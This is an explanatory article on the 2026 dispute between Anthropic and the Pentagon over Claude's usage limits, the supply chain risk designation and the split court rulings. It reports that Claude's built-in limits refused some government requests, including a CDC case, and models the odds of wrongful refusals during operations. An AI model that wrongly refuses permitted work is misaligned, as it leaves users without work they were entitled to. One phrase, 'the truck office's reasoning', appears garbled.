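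In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

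The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. A day later, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

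### Contract terms and built-in limits

Anthropic restricts Claude in three ways. It trains the model to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. On the commercial version, it runs software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Its customers also agree by contract not to use Claude for certain purposes.

The negotiations were about the contract, and a contractual use limit is a promise by the customer, not a safeguard built into the product like an air bag or a filter. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military terms and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic also could not alter a model or switch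 it off after delivering it.

Claude's built-in limits entered the dispute later, as a reason for excluding Anthropic. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court says these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The district court describes one non-military case from 2025, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to allow this use.

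The January policy would not have prevented those refusals. "Any lawful use" widens what a customer may ask for, but the model still refuses whatever it was trained to refuse. The Pentagon's lawyers came close to admitting this when they argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that an elected government should decide how to use military force, within limits set by law. A company's terms can forbid what Congress and the courts allow, and voters cannot remove the executives who write them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither of the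 disputed uses, which would mean the dispute was about who had the authority to decide.

Restrictions could also make an operation fail. According to Michael, Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but officials would have had to call the company for permission in real time. During one operation, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude, and the Pentagon became unsure whether it could depend on the model. Built-in limits add to the danger. If a model wrongly refuses a share q of requests, the chance of at least one refusal in n requests is

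1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, an operation with 5,000 requests has a 39 per cent chance of at least one refusal. A supplier's control over access can therefore be dangerous even if the supplier intends no sabotage, as the America First Policy Institute (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*) argued in the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. The TrojAI programme showed that buyers also can't easily find hidden behaviour in a new model.

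### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that mistakes could have grave consequences. He said Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

Small error rates matter a lot when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 vehicles, ten of them enemy and the rest civilian. Its software recognises 99 per cent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian ones for targets, so it picks out about ten of each. A soldier who checks each target could catch many mistakes, but a fully autonomous weapon would attack all 20 vehicles.

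On surveillance, Anthropic argued that legality was too weak a test because existing laws were not written with AI's abilities in mind. For example, officials might lawfully hold millions of separate records, too many for any staff to read together, and an AI could combine them into a profile of each resident of a city. Anthropic opposed such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

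Anthropic denied wanting a veto over operations. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Testing could settle much of the argument about reliability. The Pentagon could set a maximum rate of mistaken targets and require every supplier to meet it. The dispute over surveillance is harder to settle because the two sides disagree about who should act when the law is out of date. Congress is the obvious choice, but it may take years to act, and by then the surveillance could be routine. A company is a poor substitute for a legislature, but it can reasonably decline to sell a product for a use it considers wrong.

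### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
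| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his risk memo that the danger had grown partly because of Anthropic's hostility in the press. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. Lin could not reconcile a real fear of sabotage with Hegseth's threat to declare Claude essential to national security, Michael's friendly email, or the government's later talks about using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

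The Pentagon also failed to explain to Congress, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. It conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao treated the same events as a contract dispute. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. In their view, Claude's built-in limits and the argument over the overseas operation gave the Pentagon "ample support" for finding a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also said the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The judges found that Anthropic received prompt notice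 and a fair chance to respond.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She said the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The courts may have split partly because of the laws' wording, since an American company fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". The wording does not explain why they disagreed about motive, because both were judging the same few weeks. Their accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic would probably have lost the contract over its refusal even without the public quarrel, but the quarrel better explains why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military contractor.

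On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's evidence is that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three is a small number to generalise from.

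The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month.

### Terms for other suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic. Any company that signed a new Pentagon AI contract after 9 January has presumably accepted "any lawful use", because Hegseth's order covers all such contracts.

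OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the terms. Amodei is not a reliable source on this, because his company had just lost the business to OpenAI, and the district court's account of the facts does not include the terms OpenAI agreed to. If the layer is software that can block requests, the Pentagon accepted a safeguard that could interrupt an operation, unlike the written limit it had rejected from Anthropic.

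Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another, so military opinion was divided.

Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. The memo directly addresses the fear that a supplier might change a model during a war, and it doesn't label any company a threat. But suppliers may also need approval to strengthen a safeguard in such a model, whereas GSA's civilian clause only requires notice when guardrails become weaker.

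### The cost of refusing

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. But it told the court that the designation and the wider bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's full value. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was seeking a court order, but the government offered no evidence against the figure.

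Many of those losses would come from other customers. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Government lawyers said in court that the designation under the 2010 law did not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After the appeals court ruled on the other designation, lawyers at Blank Rome still suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

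The Pentagon's spending therefore gave it little leverage over Anthropic. Its ability to frighten away other customers gave it much more, but Anthropic still kept both limits. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she treated the bans as the government using its sovereign power, which a private buyer lacks, rather than its rights as a customer.

Other suppliers may be less willing to take the risk. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. So far, no supplier is known to have abandoned a safeguard because of this concern.

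By the truck office's reasoning, the Pentagon was always likely to place a low value on these two limits, because it would bear much of the loss from a failed operation, while most of the harm from a mistaken strike or mass surveillance would fall on other people. The comparison is imperfect, because Americans under surveillance can vote and Congress controls the Pentagon's budget.

The dispute is a poor guide to how the Pentagon would treat a technical safeguard. The Pentagon eventually bought collision avoidance for its jets and better brakes for its Humvees, which protect its own people and equipment. Software that stops an AI from misidentifying targets could save ammunition and protect friendly troops as well as civilians, so the Pentagon might well pay for it.

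One quarrel between people who had attacked each other in public also cannot show how the Pentagon would respond to a quieter refusal, which might have led to nothing worse than a lost contract. The outcome also didn't have to affect the safety of other customers' products. Military users already had their own terms, so Anthropic could have dropped both limits for the Pentagon and left its other contracts unchanged.
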